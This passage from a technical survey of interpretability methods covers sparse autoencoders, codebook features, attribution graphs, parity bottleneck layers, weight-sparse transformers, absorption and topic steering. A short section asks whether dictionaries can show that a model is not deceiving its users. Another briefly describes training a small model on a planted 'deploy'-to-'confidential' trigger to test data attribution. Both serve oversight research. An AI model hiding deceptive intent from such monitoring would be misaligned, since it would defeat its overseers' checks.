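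Anyone with access to the model can get the missing information from its gradients. For an intervention that changes the activation $H$ by $\Delta(H)$, the predicted average effect on the output $F$ is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{T}\,\nabla F(H)\big]$$

They compared this with $\rho$, the effect that a linear regression of the output on the latent's score would predict, and showed that the two differ by exactly three terms:

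$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e$$

The term $s$ arises when the output changes nonlinearly, so that the slope across texts differs from the slope at each text. The term $c$ arises when other things vary with the latent in the data but stay fixed during the intervention. The term $e$ arises when the size of the change varies across texts along with the network's sensitivity to it. In the French example, $\rho$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0, and $c$ accounts for the whole difference.

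Guo and colleagues tested both predictions in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks such as naming a country's language. For latents chosen by a statistical search, the gradient's prediction was typically 3 to 5 per cent as large as the regression's. When setting an individual latent to zero changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for the regression.

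Those last figures make regression look worse than guessing, but many of its errors were failures to predict any change. It used only the last token of the prompt, and in GPT-2 and the Gemma models about a third of the latents had an effect that was barely detectable at that token, if at all. Averaging over all tokens fixed most of that problem, but the regression still overestimated the effects.

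For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the search's top-ranked latent hardly affected the probability of "Turkish", while removing the latent ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. This example was chosen after the results were known, but the overall pattern was similar. Sets of latents chosen by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation, in every combination of model and task.

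This is a problem for anyone who finds a latent by correlation and then assumes the network uses it. It is less of a problem for someone who only uses correlation to find candidates. Guo and colleagues agree that such scores are still useful for this, and Peng and colleagues defend SAEs in the same way.

Gradients predicted the effects of steering well up to roughly a latent's natural maximum, but for most latents the predictions were badly off at five times that level, and the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration used ten times. A gradient also shows only that the output is sensitive to a direction, and the output could be sensitive to an unreadable latent or even a random direction. To show that the network uses a latent as described, a researcher would have to predict which outputs should change, as well as by how much.

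### Attribution graphs at the cutoff

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) found that, for TopK SAEs, the links in an attribution graph often depend on which latents narrowly rank among the top k.

Suppose the SAE in the next layer keeps its two highest-scoring latents. Removing a latent in the layer before it lowers B's score slightly.

| Latent | Score before | Strength before | Score after | Strength after |
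|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 |
| C | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

B's score falls by only 0.10, but C overtakes it, so B's strength falls from 1 to 0 and C's rises to 0.95. A standard attribution graph would predict a small fall in B and no change in C, because it keeps the set of active latents fixed. Li defines a latent's margin as the distance its score has to move before the selection changes, which for B is 0.05.

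In five public pairs of TopK SAEs for small Pythia models, removing one active latent changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. In one pair, the standard graph's median error was 0.739, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. When Li used the predicted scores to reselect the active latents, the error fell to 0.121.

Predicting the latents more accurately did not improve predictions of the output. Li put the predicted strengths back into the model and checked how well they reproduced the intervention's effect on subject–verb agreement. The average error was 0.285 with the updated selection, 0.146 with the original selection and 0.237 for predicting no change. The test covered only one task and one pair of SAEs.

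The reason has to do with what the SAE leaves out. When C replaces B, the reconstruction jumps from one direction to another, although the network's activation may have moved only a little. The part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct changes too, and cancels most of the jump. Li's output test held that part fixed, so it made the jump look like a real change in the network. Much of what happened was a change in the SAE's description. (In a codebook network the jump would be real, because later layers receive the codes themselves.)

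This weakens claims that one latent activates another when both are close to the cutoff. It may also help explain why dictionaries from different training runs seem to differ. Li rewrote graphs from one run using another run's latents and recovered 85 per cent of their content, measured by squared size. When Li used only the second run's active latents, the figure fell to 47 per cent. Adding back the tenth of the inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered about three quarters of the difference.

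The problem depends on the type of SAE. With a ReLU SAE, strengths fall smoothly to zero, and the standard graph's error was only 0.075. The cross-layer transcoders behind the Dallas graph often use JumpReLU, which has a sudden cutoff. Li did not measure how often this cutoff causes such changes.

Defenders of attribution graphs can also point out that the standard graph did better at predicting the output, which is usually what researchers want to explain. And researchers can run the intervention, as Lindsey and colleagues did, instead of relying on the graph's predictions. In Li's timings on a graphics processor, rerunning the model was over three times faster than making the improved prediction.

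### A test that both sides could accept

The state machine could provide a fair test, because researchers know which digits can follow each state. They could train a transformer without codebooks on it, then fit one fully trained SAE and one soft-frozen SAE. An analyst would label the latents using only the text that activates them. For a sample of states, the analyst would then predict the effect of replacing one state's latents with another's, at their usual strengths.

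Researchers would make each swap in the original network and leave the SAE's reconstruction error in place, so a poor reconstruction could not affect the result. If the network switched to the new state's digits much more reliably with the fully trained latents, that would be strong evidence that SAE training finds directions the network uses. If the soft-frozen latents worked just as well, even a successful swap would be weak evidence that an SAE had found the right directions. Researchers would also run the same test on groups of neurons, whose circuits have already done well on faithfulness, to learn whether either dictionary was worth training.

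## What it costs to build codes into a network

If later layers receive only codes, all information must pass through them to reach the output. This removes most of the worry that a dictionary describes something the network ignores, although later layers can still ignore a particular code. However, the analyst is now explaining a new network, and has to check whether it is as capable as the original and how much more it costs to train and run.

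### What codebooks cost

Tamkin and colleagues made their 24-layer Wikipedia model by adding codebooks to Pythia-410M. For comparison, they trained the unmodified Pythia-410M and a smaller Pythia model on the same articles.

| Model | Active codes per codebook | Next-token accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 410M, no codebooks | – | 50.52 |
| 160M, no codebooks | – | 46.75 |
| 410M, attention codebooks | 8 | 46.68 |
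| 410M, attention codebooks | 64 | 48.44 |
| 410M, one codebook per MLP | 100 | 42.47 |
| 410M, 16 codebooks per MLP | 64 | 48.46 |

The version they analyse, with eight codes per head, predicts about as well as a model with well under half as many parameters. Accuracy falls by 3.8 percentage points, which is 7.6 per cent of the original accuracy, so the "less than 5 per cent" in the FAR.AI summary is right only if it means percentage points. The codebooks also add about 246 million parameters, because each of the 384 heads has 10,000 codes of 64 numbers.

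MLP codebooks did worse, and raising $k$ helped less and less. Tamkin and colleagues recovered most of the loss with grouped codebooks, which split the MLP's output into 16 chunks and give each chunk its own codebook. However, 16 codebooks with 64 active codes each make 1,024 active codes, as many as there are numbers in the output, so the description is sparse only relative to the size of the codebooks.

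Adding codebooks affected accuracy much less in the one-layer model trained on children's stories. Attention codebooks lowered its accuracy from 59.27 to 57.91 per cent, while MLP codebooks raised it slightly, to 59.47 per cent.

Codebook models also generate text more slowly, because each codebook has to compare its input with every code. The 410M model fell from 14.8 tokens per second to 4.6, or to 7.2 with FAISS, a library for fast similarity search. A 70M model fell from 57.5 to 27.9, or to 37.4 with FAISS. Speed thus dropped by 35 to 69 per cent, and the larger model slowed more. These are 2023 figures for a first implementation, and Tamkin and colleagues expected better software to narrow the gap.

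### A dictionary computed from index numbers

Much of the overhead comes from storing a learned dictionary at every layer and loading it from memory. The ParityTransformer, described in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026), avoids this by calculating each feature's direction from the feature's index number when needed, instead of learning a dictionary.

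It writes the number in binary. Each coordinate of the direction has a fixed list of bits to check. If an even number of them are 1, the coordinate is positive, and otherwise it is negative. Here is a small version with three-bit numbers and four coordinates:

| Coordinate | Bits checked | Feature 3 (011) | Feature 5 (101) | Feature 6 (110) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | ½ | −½ | −½ |
| 2 | second | −½ | ½ | −½ |
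| 3 | first and third | −½ | ½ | −½ |
| 4 | all three | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Features 5 and 6 are at right angles, and feature 3 has a cosine similarity of −0.5 with one and 0.5 with the other. The eight possible numbers give eight directions in four dimensions, and no two have a cosine similarity above 0.5 in absolute value.

For a layer of width $d$, Mack and colleagues choose the lists of bits so that any two directions $\phi_i$ and $\phi_j$ satisfy

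$$|\phi_i \cdot \phi_j| \le \frac{2}{\sqrt{d}} + \frac{1}{d}$$

This is about 0.06 for a width of 1,024 and 0.04 for 2,048. The proof uses the fact that multiplying the signs of two directions, coordinate by coordinate, gives the signs of a third direction in the same family. The similarity of the first two therefore depends only on how evenly the third splits between plus and minus, and a known theorem about such sums limits the imbalance. The construction supplies up to $d^2$ directions, over a million at a width of 1,024. The model also uses the layer's ordinary coordinates as its first $d$ features.

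The guarantee covers pairs of features, but the 1.3-billion-parameter model has 48 features active at once. If all were equally strong, interference from the other 47 could in the worst case add up to about twice the reading of the feature being measured. With random signs, the interference would be more like 15 per cent.

Comparing every feature with every activation would still be slow, so the model searches a hierarchy. In the three-level version, it scores 1,024 coordinates and keeps 16. Each of those has 256 "children" on the next level. The model keeps 32 of these children in total, then 64 of their children. This takes about 13,000 comparisons instead of more than 130,000. But the links between parents and children are chosen at random before training, so a feature that matches the activation well can stay off because none of its parents is active.

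The ParityTransformer's features are sparse but not discrete. Unlike Tamkin and colleagues' codes, its active features have continuous strengths, which can be negative. Mack and colleagues found that a feature's positive and negative values usually correspond to unrelated concepts, so they count each feature as two. This is an example, in a trained network, of Tamkin and colleagues' objection that a single direction can hold several features.

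### The training bill

Mack and colleagues trained ParityTransformers with about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, then measured how much text ordinary dense models of the same size needed to reach about the same loss. They also compared the ParityTransformers' training speed with that of models using learned TopK dictionaries.

| Two-level model | Tokens needed, compared with dense | Time per token, compared with dense | Time per token with learned dictionaries, compared with dense |
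|---|---|---|---|
| 200M | 9.4 times | 1.47 times | 4.62 times |
| 1.3B | 6.7 times | 1.22 times | 3.15 times |

A 1.3B ParityTransformer costs an estimated 8 to 14 times as much to train as an equally capable dense model. The lower figure is 6.7 times 1.22. The upper figure appears to replace the 1.22 with 2.1, the slowdown measured on a small three-level model. The slowest large version timed took 1.55 times as long per token, and using that slowdown instead would reduce the upper figure to about 10.

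This is cheap in absolute terms, at about $640 for a 1.3B model. But the dense model reached the target after only 3 billion tokens, a little over two per parameter, and the ratio could be different for models trained more thoroughly. Matching a dense model at one level of loss also doesn't establish Mack and colleagues' claim that the bottleneck imposes "no obvious ceiling" on ability.

For most comparisons with SAEs, they used a version of the large model trained with two extra losses, which encourage more selective features and better reconstruction. That version was somewhat less capable. It scored 26.4 per cent on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, compared with 31.1 per cent without the extra losses and 29.3 per cent for the dense model. The headline figure therefore leaves out some of the capability given up for readability.

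### What the money bought

Parity features did slightly better than SAE latents at detecting known concepts. They also showed almost no absorption, which happens when a general latent stays off because a more specific one already includes its information. For example, a latent for words beginning with S might miss "snake" because "snake" has its own latent. The hierarchy may help prevent absorption, since a feature can be active only when its parent is.

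Automated descriptions of parity features were worse, scoring 0.796 compared with 0.859 for a TopK SAE and 0.891 for a Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries of several sizes.

Mack and colleagues tested causal effects with pairs of prompts such as "The nurse said that" and "The doctor said that". They edited features to bring the first prompt's activation closer to the second's, then checked whether the model now preferred the other pronoun. They did the same for sentences about who receives an object and for numbers that must exceed an earlier one. Parity features needed fewer edits than SAE latents on all three tasks. But counting edits gives parity features an advantage, because one parity edit could swap one feature for another, while the same swap takes two SAE edits, one for each latent. The number task also had only 17 to 23 usable pairs.

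In the steering test, a language model scored how far the text moved towards each of 100 concepts, on a scale from 0 to 2. The ParityTransformer's best average was about 0.23, compared with 0.18 for the dense model with an SAE, and its text stayed more fluent as steering grew stronger. Both scores are low, since 0.5 on the judge's scale meant "very subtle hints". Mack and colleagues suggest that later bottlenecks discard the unnatural parts of an edit, which would explain the better fluency.

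They also taught a small ParityTransformer to follow "deploy" with "confidential", then searched a collection of documents for the ones that had taught it this. Parity features found them about as well as SAE latents did, although both had low precision. Parity features have the advantage of being available at every MLP without training an SAE.

In the large-model comparisons, the ParityTransformer was trained on nearly seven times as much text as the dense model used for the SAEs. This is fair if the aim is to compare models of equal ability, but some of the differences may come from the longer training rather than the bottleneck.

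### Whether the directions matter

Mack and colleagues chose a fixed dictionary because they hypothesize that any nearly orthogonal dictionary with more entries than dimensions will produce interpretable features if the network can use only a few entries at a time. If they are right, we can't learn anything about the network from the directions themselves. The direction of feature 5,000, for example, is set by the binary digits of 5,000. Training determines what the feature is used for, and a second training run might use it for something else.

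In that case researchers could still discover which concepts a network represents with a feature, but they would not be discovering the directions that represent those concepts. Two networks could have the same concepts and no matching codes. It would also matter less whether a codebook learns the "right" vectors, since the network can adapt to whatever vectors it has.

The hypothesis doesn't apply to dictionaries for a finished network. SAEs with random frozen directions edited facts poorly because the network they described could not adapt to those directions. The evidence for built-in codes is also limited. Mack and colleagues tested only one family of dictionaries, and their comparison with learned dictionaries inside the network measured only speed. Researchers could train several networks with different fixed dictionaries and others with learned ones, then compare which concepts get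 their own feature. The descriptions of parity features were weaker, so learned directions might be easier to interpret.

### Removing connections

A sparse code limits how many codes are active at once, but the MLP that takes it as input can still combine all the active ones through dense weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead set most of the weights to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is non-zero. They also make the activations mildly sparse, with about a quarter non-zero.

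They trained these models on Python code and looked for the smallest part of each model that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar overall loss. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the detector to find the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

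Another circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the previous tokens, and if the average is high enough, a later head makes the model output two closing brackets. Two brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in forty give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in ten. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This successful prediction is stronger evidence for their explanation than an ablation, because nobody had built the failure into the test. The circuit also represents depth by the strength of the signal, so an on-or-off code would lose that information.

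Models with sparse weights need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as equally capable dense models. Mack and colleagues present the ParityTransformer as a practical middle ground. Its parity features let a person read what enters an MLP, while sparse weights also let a person follow how one neuron affects the next. Even so, a researcher needed about a day for each of the three circuits that Gao and colleagues explained in detail.

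They also partly address the problem of explaining a new network instead of an existing one. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model's probability of a single quotation mark rose sharply. A similar edit for colons at the end of a line worked less well. These are two tests on a four-layer model, so they show only that the idea is workable.

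### Cheaper forms of sparsity

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) makes the network's own neurons sparse, without a separate dictionary. Its five-layer model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP and keeps only the eight most active on each token. A dense model reached the same loss with MLPs an eighth as wide.

Automatic descriptions of the sparse neurons predicted their activity correctly 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for the dense model of equal loss. A dense model of equal width scored 66.7 per cent, so most of the gain came from sparsity. Across 35 models, the loss roughly followed

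$$L = 1.70\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015}$$

where $M$ is the MLP's width as a multiple of the residual stream's and $K$ is the number of active neurons. By this formula, going from 64 active neurons to 8 requires MLPs about 2.3 times as wide. Going from no limit to 8 took a factor of eight.

A network like this can be worth building just to test interpretability methods, because its neurons are known. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on one of its MLPs, with the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity, and checked whether the latents matched the known neurons. The average similarity between a neuron's output direction and the nearest latent was 0.465 for the SAE and 0.709 for the transcoder. The SAE did badly even though the MLP's output was a sparse sum of fixed directions, as SAEs assume.

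The overhead also depends on how many layers have to be sparse. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) trains sparse features into a model that matches images with text, and the model performs comparably to the dense version. Expanding the image representation 72-fold, from 768 numbers, adds 14 per cent to the image encoder's parameters. Memory is the tighter limit, since 72-fold was the largest expansion that fit on processors with 80 gigabytes.

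### Codes that are necessary but unreadable

Training rewards a network for predicting text through its bottleneck, whether or not people can describe the codes it uses. Parity features had worse descriptions than SAE latents, even though the MLPs receive only parity features as input. Mack and colleagues also tried putting the bottleneck before the attention sublayers, but left it out because the features were harder to interpret, though the loss was similar.

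Gao and colleagues found that on more complex tasks, their models still spread concepts over several nodes that also do other things. They suggest that wider models might fix this, but also that a little superposition may be useful to a network. They have not managed to keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

The sparse neurons in the story model look better, since Korznikov and colleagues picked 20 at random, examined them by hand, and found a clear meaning in every one. But children's stories mostly require neurons like the one for loud noises or the one for the moral at the end. The model is too small to represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world, so its scores are weak evidence of how readable a more capable sparse model's neurons would be.

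## How much of a network's behaviour the codes account for

An analyst could understand every code they looked at and still understand little of the network, because the codes may account for only part of what it does. Coverage can mean at least four things:

- how many of the network's sublayers have codes
- how much of an activation vector the units rebuild
- how many of the concepts that the network represents have a unit
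- how often a concept's unit is active when the concept is present

A dictionary could reconstruct 99 per cent of the variance at one layer and still have no latent for a rare disease, because a concept that hardly ever occurs adds almost nothing to the variance. Zhang and Wang count completeness among their criteria, but they too measure it by reconstruction, because nobody has a full list of a language model's concepts.

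### Parts of the network without codes

The language models that Tamkin and colleagues steered have codebooks on their attention heads but not on their MLPs, which hold about two thirds of the weights in each layer with the usual fourfold expansion. None of the Wikipedia models described in the paper has codebooks on both kinds of sublayer, so an analyst can't list the whole state of any of them.

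The state-machine network has codes throughout. Its 20 codebooks hold 200,000 codes, but only 13,855 of them, about 7 per cent, were ever active during an evaluation on 1.3 million tokens. A code that is never active has no effect on the output, so the inactive codes aren't a gap in coverage.

The gap in understanding is among the active codes. About 84 per cent of them belong to attention heads, while the detailed measurements of states concern the MLPs. Tamkin and colleagues mention codes with no discernible pattern but don't say how many there are. Other codes have a clear pattern that isn't a state. One is active on the 9 in the sequence 4, 8, 9, whether the digits are state 48 followed by the first digit of the next state or the last digit of one state followed by state 89. But swapping the MLP codes changed the network's predictions far more than swapping the attention codes, so the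 best-understood codes account for more of the behaviour than their number suggests.

Unused ("dead") latents in an SAE are also mainly wasted capacity. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found changes to training that left few dead latents even in the largest SAEs they tried.

The choice of layer limits coverage further. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes SAEs trained only on the residual stream halfway through the model. The researchers chose the residual stream partly because it is smaller than the MLP's hidden layer, so training takes less compute, and they chose the middle of the model because they expected abstract features there. These dictionaries can't include features that the model computes only in later layers.

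### What a dictionary fails to rebuild

An SAE's error is the activation minus its reconstruction. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of this error they could predict from the activation itself. They fitted a matrix $B$ that splits each activation into three parts:

$$x = \hat{x} + Bx + n$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction, $Bx$ is the part of the error that a linear map can predict, and $n$ is the rest, which the paper calls nonlinear error.

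Suppose an SAE has no latent for the second coordinate and rebuilds (3, 2) as (3, 0). The error is (0, 2). On every token the error equals the second coordinate, so a linear map predicts it perfectly. In the triangle example, no linear map can predict the error. The SAE rebuilt A alone and B alone exactly but returned half the correct vector when both were on, and a linear map that gives zero for A and zero for B must also give zero for their sum.

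Engels and colleagues used public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, fitting the map on 150,000 activations and testing it on another 97,000. Depending on the SAE, it predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error. Predicting only the error's squared length worked better, accounting for 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in that length. Larger SAEs tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

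Predicting part of the error with the matrix $B$ doesn't explain that part, because $B$ mixes thousands of coordinates and none of its entries has a description. Splitting the error into linear and nonlinear parts does help in judging whether larger dictionaries will close the gap. When Engels and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes with about the same number of active latents, the linear part shrank as the dictionary grew. The nonlinear part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers and fell somewhat in other layers, although fewer SAEs were available there to establish the trend.

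Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had already found that reconstruction error falls towards a constant above zero as dictionaries grow. They suggested that activations may contain some dense structure that no sparse dictionary can capture. Both results are extrapolations from existing dictionary sizes, but both imply that adding latents would remove only part of the error.

The encoder doesn't seem to be the main cause. Engels and colleagues kept the decoder and used a slower method to solve for the strengths on each token, which should correct mistakes like the one in the triangle. This method reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

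They also trained new SAEs on each part of the error from one dictionary. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59 per cent of its variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the linear part, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on readability. These differences fit the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that the original dictionary lacks a latent for, but they are too small to prove it. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved next-token prediction roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the nonlinear part isn't just noise.

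In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) argues that a large enough catalogue of features would describe a model completely only if the model represented everything as combinations of directions and each direction stood for one concept. A nonlinear remainder that doesn't shrink as the catalogue grows would count against the first assumption.

A codebook leaves no such remainder. Whatever its codes can't carry is lost to the network too, so the cost appears as lower accuracy.

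In an attribution graph, the remainder appears as nodes without descriptions, and an explanation can't be traced back beyond them. By their own estimate, Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The remainder is only one reason for the failures, since the graphs also don't explain why an attention head attended to particular tokens. The Dallas graph is one of the successes, so it isn't typical of the method's results.

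### Concepts without a latent

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest dictionary. The model evidently represents the other boroughs somehow, so an analyst who found no latent for one of them would be wrong to conclude that the model does not represent it.

Rare concepts are the most likely to lack a latent. Engels and colleagues report that Templeton and colleagues looked for latents for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that how often a concept occurs predicts whether a dictionary learns it. This is unsurprising, because SAE training favours changes that reduce the average error. Suppose a new latent for a rare concept would lower the squared error by 1 once in every million tokens, an average reduction of 0.000001 per token. Splitting a common latent might lower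 the error by only 0.01 each time, but if that latent is active on one token in a hundred, the average reduction is 0.0001. That is a hundred times as much, so training will split the common latent first.

Larger dictionaries pick up some missing concepts. In the stitching experiments on GPT-2, some latents in larger SAEs carried information that the smaller ones lacked. But there are many rare concepts, and the ones a safety researcher cares about may be among them. For example, a model might hardly ever represent an intention to deceive its users while processing the text used to train a dictionary.

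It is harder to say which concepts lack a code in the codebook language models. Tamkin and colleagues found their examples by reading the text on which codes were active, which can only reveal concepts that have a code. To find concepts without one, someone would have to list concepts that the model has demonstrably learned, as with the boroughs, and look for a code for each.

### Latents that miss some cases

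A concept can have a code that is active for only some of the concept's occurrences. Suppose a concept occurs 1,000 times in a collection of text, and its code is active for 620 of them.

| | Code active | Code inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 600 | 400 |
| Concept absent | 20 | all other text |

The code's precision is 600/620, or 97 per cent, so someone who reads the text on which it is active will find almost no mistakes. Its recall is only 60 per cent, because it is off in 400 of the 1,000 cases where the concept is present. Switching the code off can't directly affect those 400 cases. If the network's behaviour changes only in the other 600, the analyst may conclude that the network only partly relies on the concept, when the actual reason is that the code misses some of the concept's occurrences.

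Most descriptions of codes and latents come from text that activates them, so they are much better evidence of precision than of recall.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) traced many of these misses to absorption, in which a more specific latent is active in place of a general one. In a Gemma-2-2B dictionary, for example, a latent that seems to respond to words beginning with S is off on "short". A latent for the word "short" is active instead, and its direction includes some of the "begins with S" direction, so the general latent isn't needed.

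Sparsity encourages absorption whenever one feature always occurs with another, for the same reason that it favours a "blue square" latent. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent remains in the dictionary and works as expected on most other words.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features at right angles in 50 dimensions. One feature was active on 25 per cent of inputs and the others on 5 per cent each. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. The researchers then made one of the rarer features occur only alongside the common one. The SAE still learned the correct direction for the common feature, but that feature's latent stayed off whenever the rarer one was present, so its recall fell to 80 per cent. Four features fit easily in 50 dimensions, so superposition isn't the cause.

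In Gemma, they also tested which latent the model relied on. They prompted it for a word's first letter and measured how much higher it scored the right letter than the others. On "short", deleting the "short" latent reduced this gap far more than deleting any other. When they removed the "begins with S" component from that latent before deleting it, the deletion had no significant effect. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to "begins with S" as the main latent's was, but on this word it was about five times as active, which compensated for the lower similarity.

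Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. First-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall when few latents were active per token, and the reverse when many were. No SAE's latents identified first letters as well as an ordinary linear classifier trained on labelled words.

Their measure probably misses some cases of absorption, because it counts only those where the general latent is completely off and one other latent clearly takes its place. But first letters may be unusually prone to absorption, since every common word has a fixed spelling and may well have its own latent. The rate for more abstract concepts could be quite different.

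Codebooks have no sparsity penalty, but they allow only a fixed number of active codes. If a head can use only one code per token, it can't activate separate codes for "begins with S" and "short", so it has to represent both facts with one code or leave one out. With eight codes, it can represent more facts separately, though a more specific code could still replace a general one. Nobody seems to have measured this.

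### Testing latents on similar text

Measuring recall requires labelled examples of the concept. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided the need for labels by having a language model read 15 snippets that activate a latent and write ten new ones like them. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new snippets that activate it.

To check that the new snippets were similar to the originals, people who didn't know where each snippet came from judged 62 that had failed to activate the latent. They rated 79 per cent of these indistinguishable from the originals and only one unrelated. For genuine activating text, they rated 83 per cent indistinguishable.

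Of the latents tested in a million-latent dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, 1,347 had high readability scores, and only 82 of these were active on half or fewer of their new snippets. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries of about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Sensitivity also fell with dictionary size in seven SAE designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, which researchers developed partly to avoid the problems of large dictionaries. So although larger dictionaries have latents for more concepts, their average latent is a less reliable detector.

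These averages leave out many latents. Tian and colleagues kept a latent only if it had at least 15 activating examples in two million tokens and nearly all of its snippets still activated it when cut to about 20 tokens. In the million-latent dictionaries, 79 per cent of latents failed one of these tests. The rarest latents and those that need a long context are therefore mostly missing from the results.

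High sensitivity also doesn't guarantee high recall, because a latent can respond consistently to the kind of text that activates it without responding to everything its label covers. If a "begins with S" latent is never active on "short", none of its examples will feature that word, and the language model may not include it either. The latent could then score well on sensitivity while missing every "short".

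### Showing that something is absent

Even when a code misses many occurrences of a concept, its activation can be nearly conclusive evidence that the concept is present. Suppose the 1,000 occurrences in the worked example fall in 1,000 different passages out of 10,000. Before checking the code, the chance that a passage contains the concept is 10 per cent. If the code is active, the chance rises to 97 per cent. If it is inactive, the chance falls only to 400/9,380, or about 4 per cent, a reduction of little more than half.

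A claim that a concept is absent depends on all four kinds of coverage. The concept could be present in a sublayer without codes, in the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't rebuild, or in a latent that nobody has labelled correctly. It could also be present while its correctly labelled latent is off. Showing that a model is not being deceptive means ruling out all four possibilities. One reliable sign is enough to show that it is, if there is also evidence that the sign means deception and not just talk about it.

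Checking several latents for the same concept helps only if they miss different cases. Two latents that each miss 40 per cent of cases would together miss 16 per cent if their misses were independent. With absorption, the misses usually aren't independent, because the same specific latent can fire in place of every general one. If the analyst has labelled examples of the concept, a linear classifier is safer, and the analyst can measure its recall directly.

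Claims that a network lacks something would be easier to check if every sublayer had a codebook, since there would be no remainder that the codes didn't account for. The analyst would still need a correct description of every active code, including those in which nobody could find a pattern.

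## Whether codes give better control than neurons or directions

Steering a network requires much less than a full account of how it works. To make a model write about football, an analyst needs only a few codes that push the text that way, even if other football codes go unnoticed. Tamkin and colleagues present this kind of control as a main advantage of codebooks. Their evidence is the state-machine swaps and an experiment on topics.

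### Steering towards a topic

They used the Wikipedia and children's stories models with eight active codes per attention head. To find topic codes, they looked for codes active on more than half of the tokens in some passage. They then read the text that activated each candidate and kept the ones that were often active on other passages about the same topic. For football, this left 18 codes.

They switched the topic codes on at every token of the prompt and the text that followed. In a mild version, the topic code replaced the least similar of the eight codes its head had chosen. In a strong version, eight copies of the topic code replaced all eight. A text counted as on topic if it contained at least one of a short list of keywords.

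| Topic | Unsteered (%) | One code replaced (%) | All codes replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wikipedia model* | | | |
| Video games | 2.5 | 55.0 | 75.0 |
| Football | 7.5 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| Films | 27.5 | 42.5 | 90.0 |
| Songs | 20.0 | 32.5 | 85.0 |
| *Children's stories model* | | | |
| Dragons | 2.5 | 65.0 | – |
| Slides | 2.5 | 95.0 | – |
| Friends | 42.5 | 75.0 | – |
| Flowers | 0.0 | 90.0 | – |
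| Fire | 2.5 | 100.0 | – |
| Babies | 0.0 | 90.0 | – |
| Princesses | 40.0 | 87.5 | – |

The mild version has a large effect even though it changes few codes. For football, it replaces 18 of the 3,072 codes active on each token. The topic also tends to appear where it fits, often many words after the prompt. When the model was steered towards football and given the opening "The war was fought", it moved on to the summer of 1946 and a team in an American football league.

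The scoring is crude, though. The only keyword for video games was "game", so a report of a football match would count. One mention was enough, so a story about a girl who loves the gym counted as a baby story because her mother asks for help putting the baby in the crib. The samples also seem small, since every percentage is a multiple of 2.5, which suggests 40 texts per condition. If so, the mild version raised the number of film texts from 11 to 17 and song texts from 8 to 13, and either rise could be due to chance.

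The scores also leave out the quality of the text. Tamkin and colleagues describe the steered children's stories as often incoherent but did not measure coherence. In one, for example, a big cake wants to escape and explore the world, and asks its mother for help.

The experiment shows that codes can steer these models. It does not show that codes steer better than other methods, because it did not compare them with neurons, with directions added to the original network, or with prompting. Although the models were not trained to follow instructions, opening the text with a sentence about football would probably have produced more text about football.

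### No strength to tune

Researchers who steer with a direction must choose where to add it and how strongly. Adding too little has no effect, and adding too much makes the text incoherent. Tamkin and colleagues argue that codes avoid this search because researchers can tell which head to change from the text that activates a code, and a code has only one strength.

The drawback is that a single code can only be on or off. Someone who wants slightly more cheerful text can turn a latent up a little, but can't do the same with a code. Tamkin and colleagues tested only topics, where a text is either about dragons or not, and left sentiment and style for later work.

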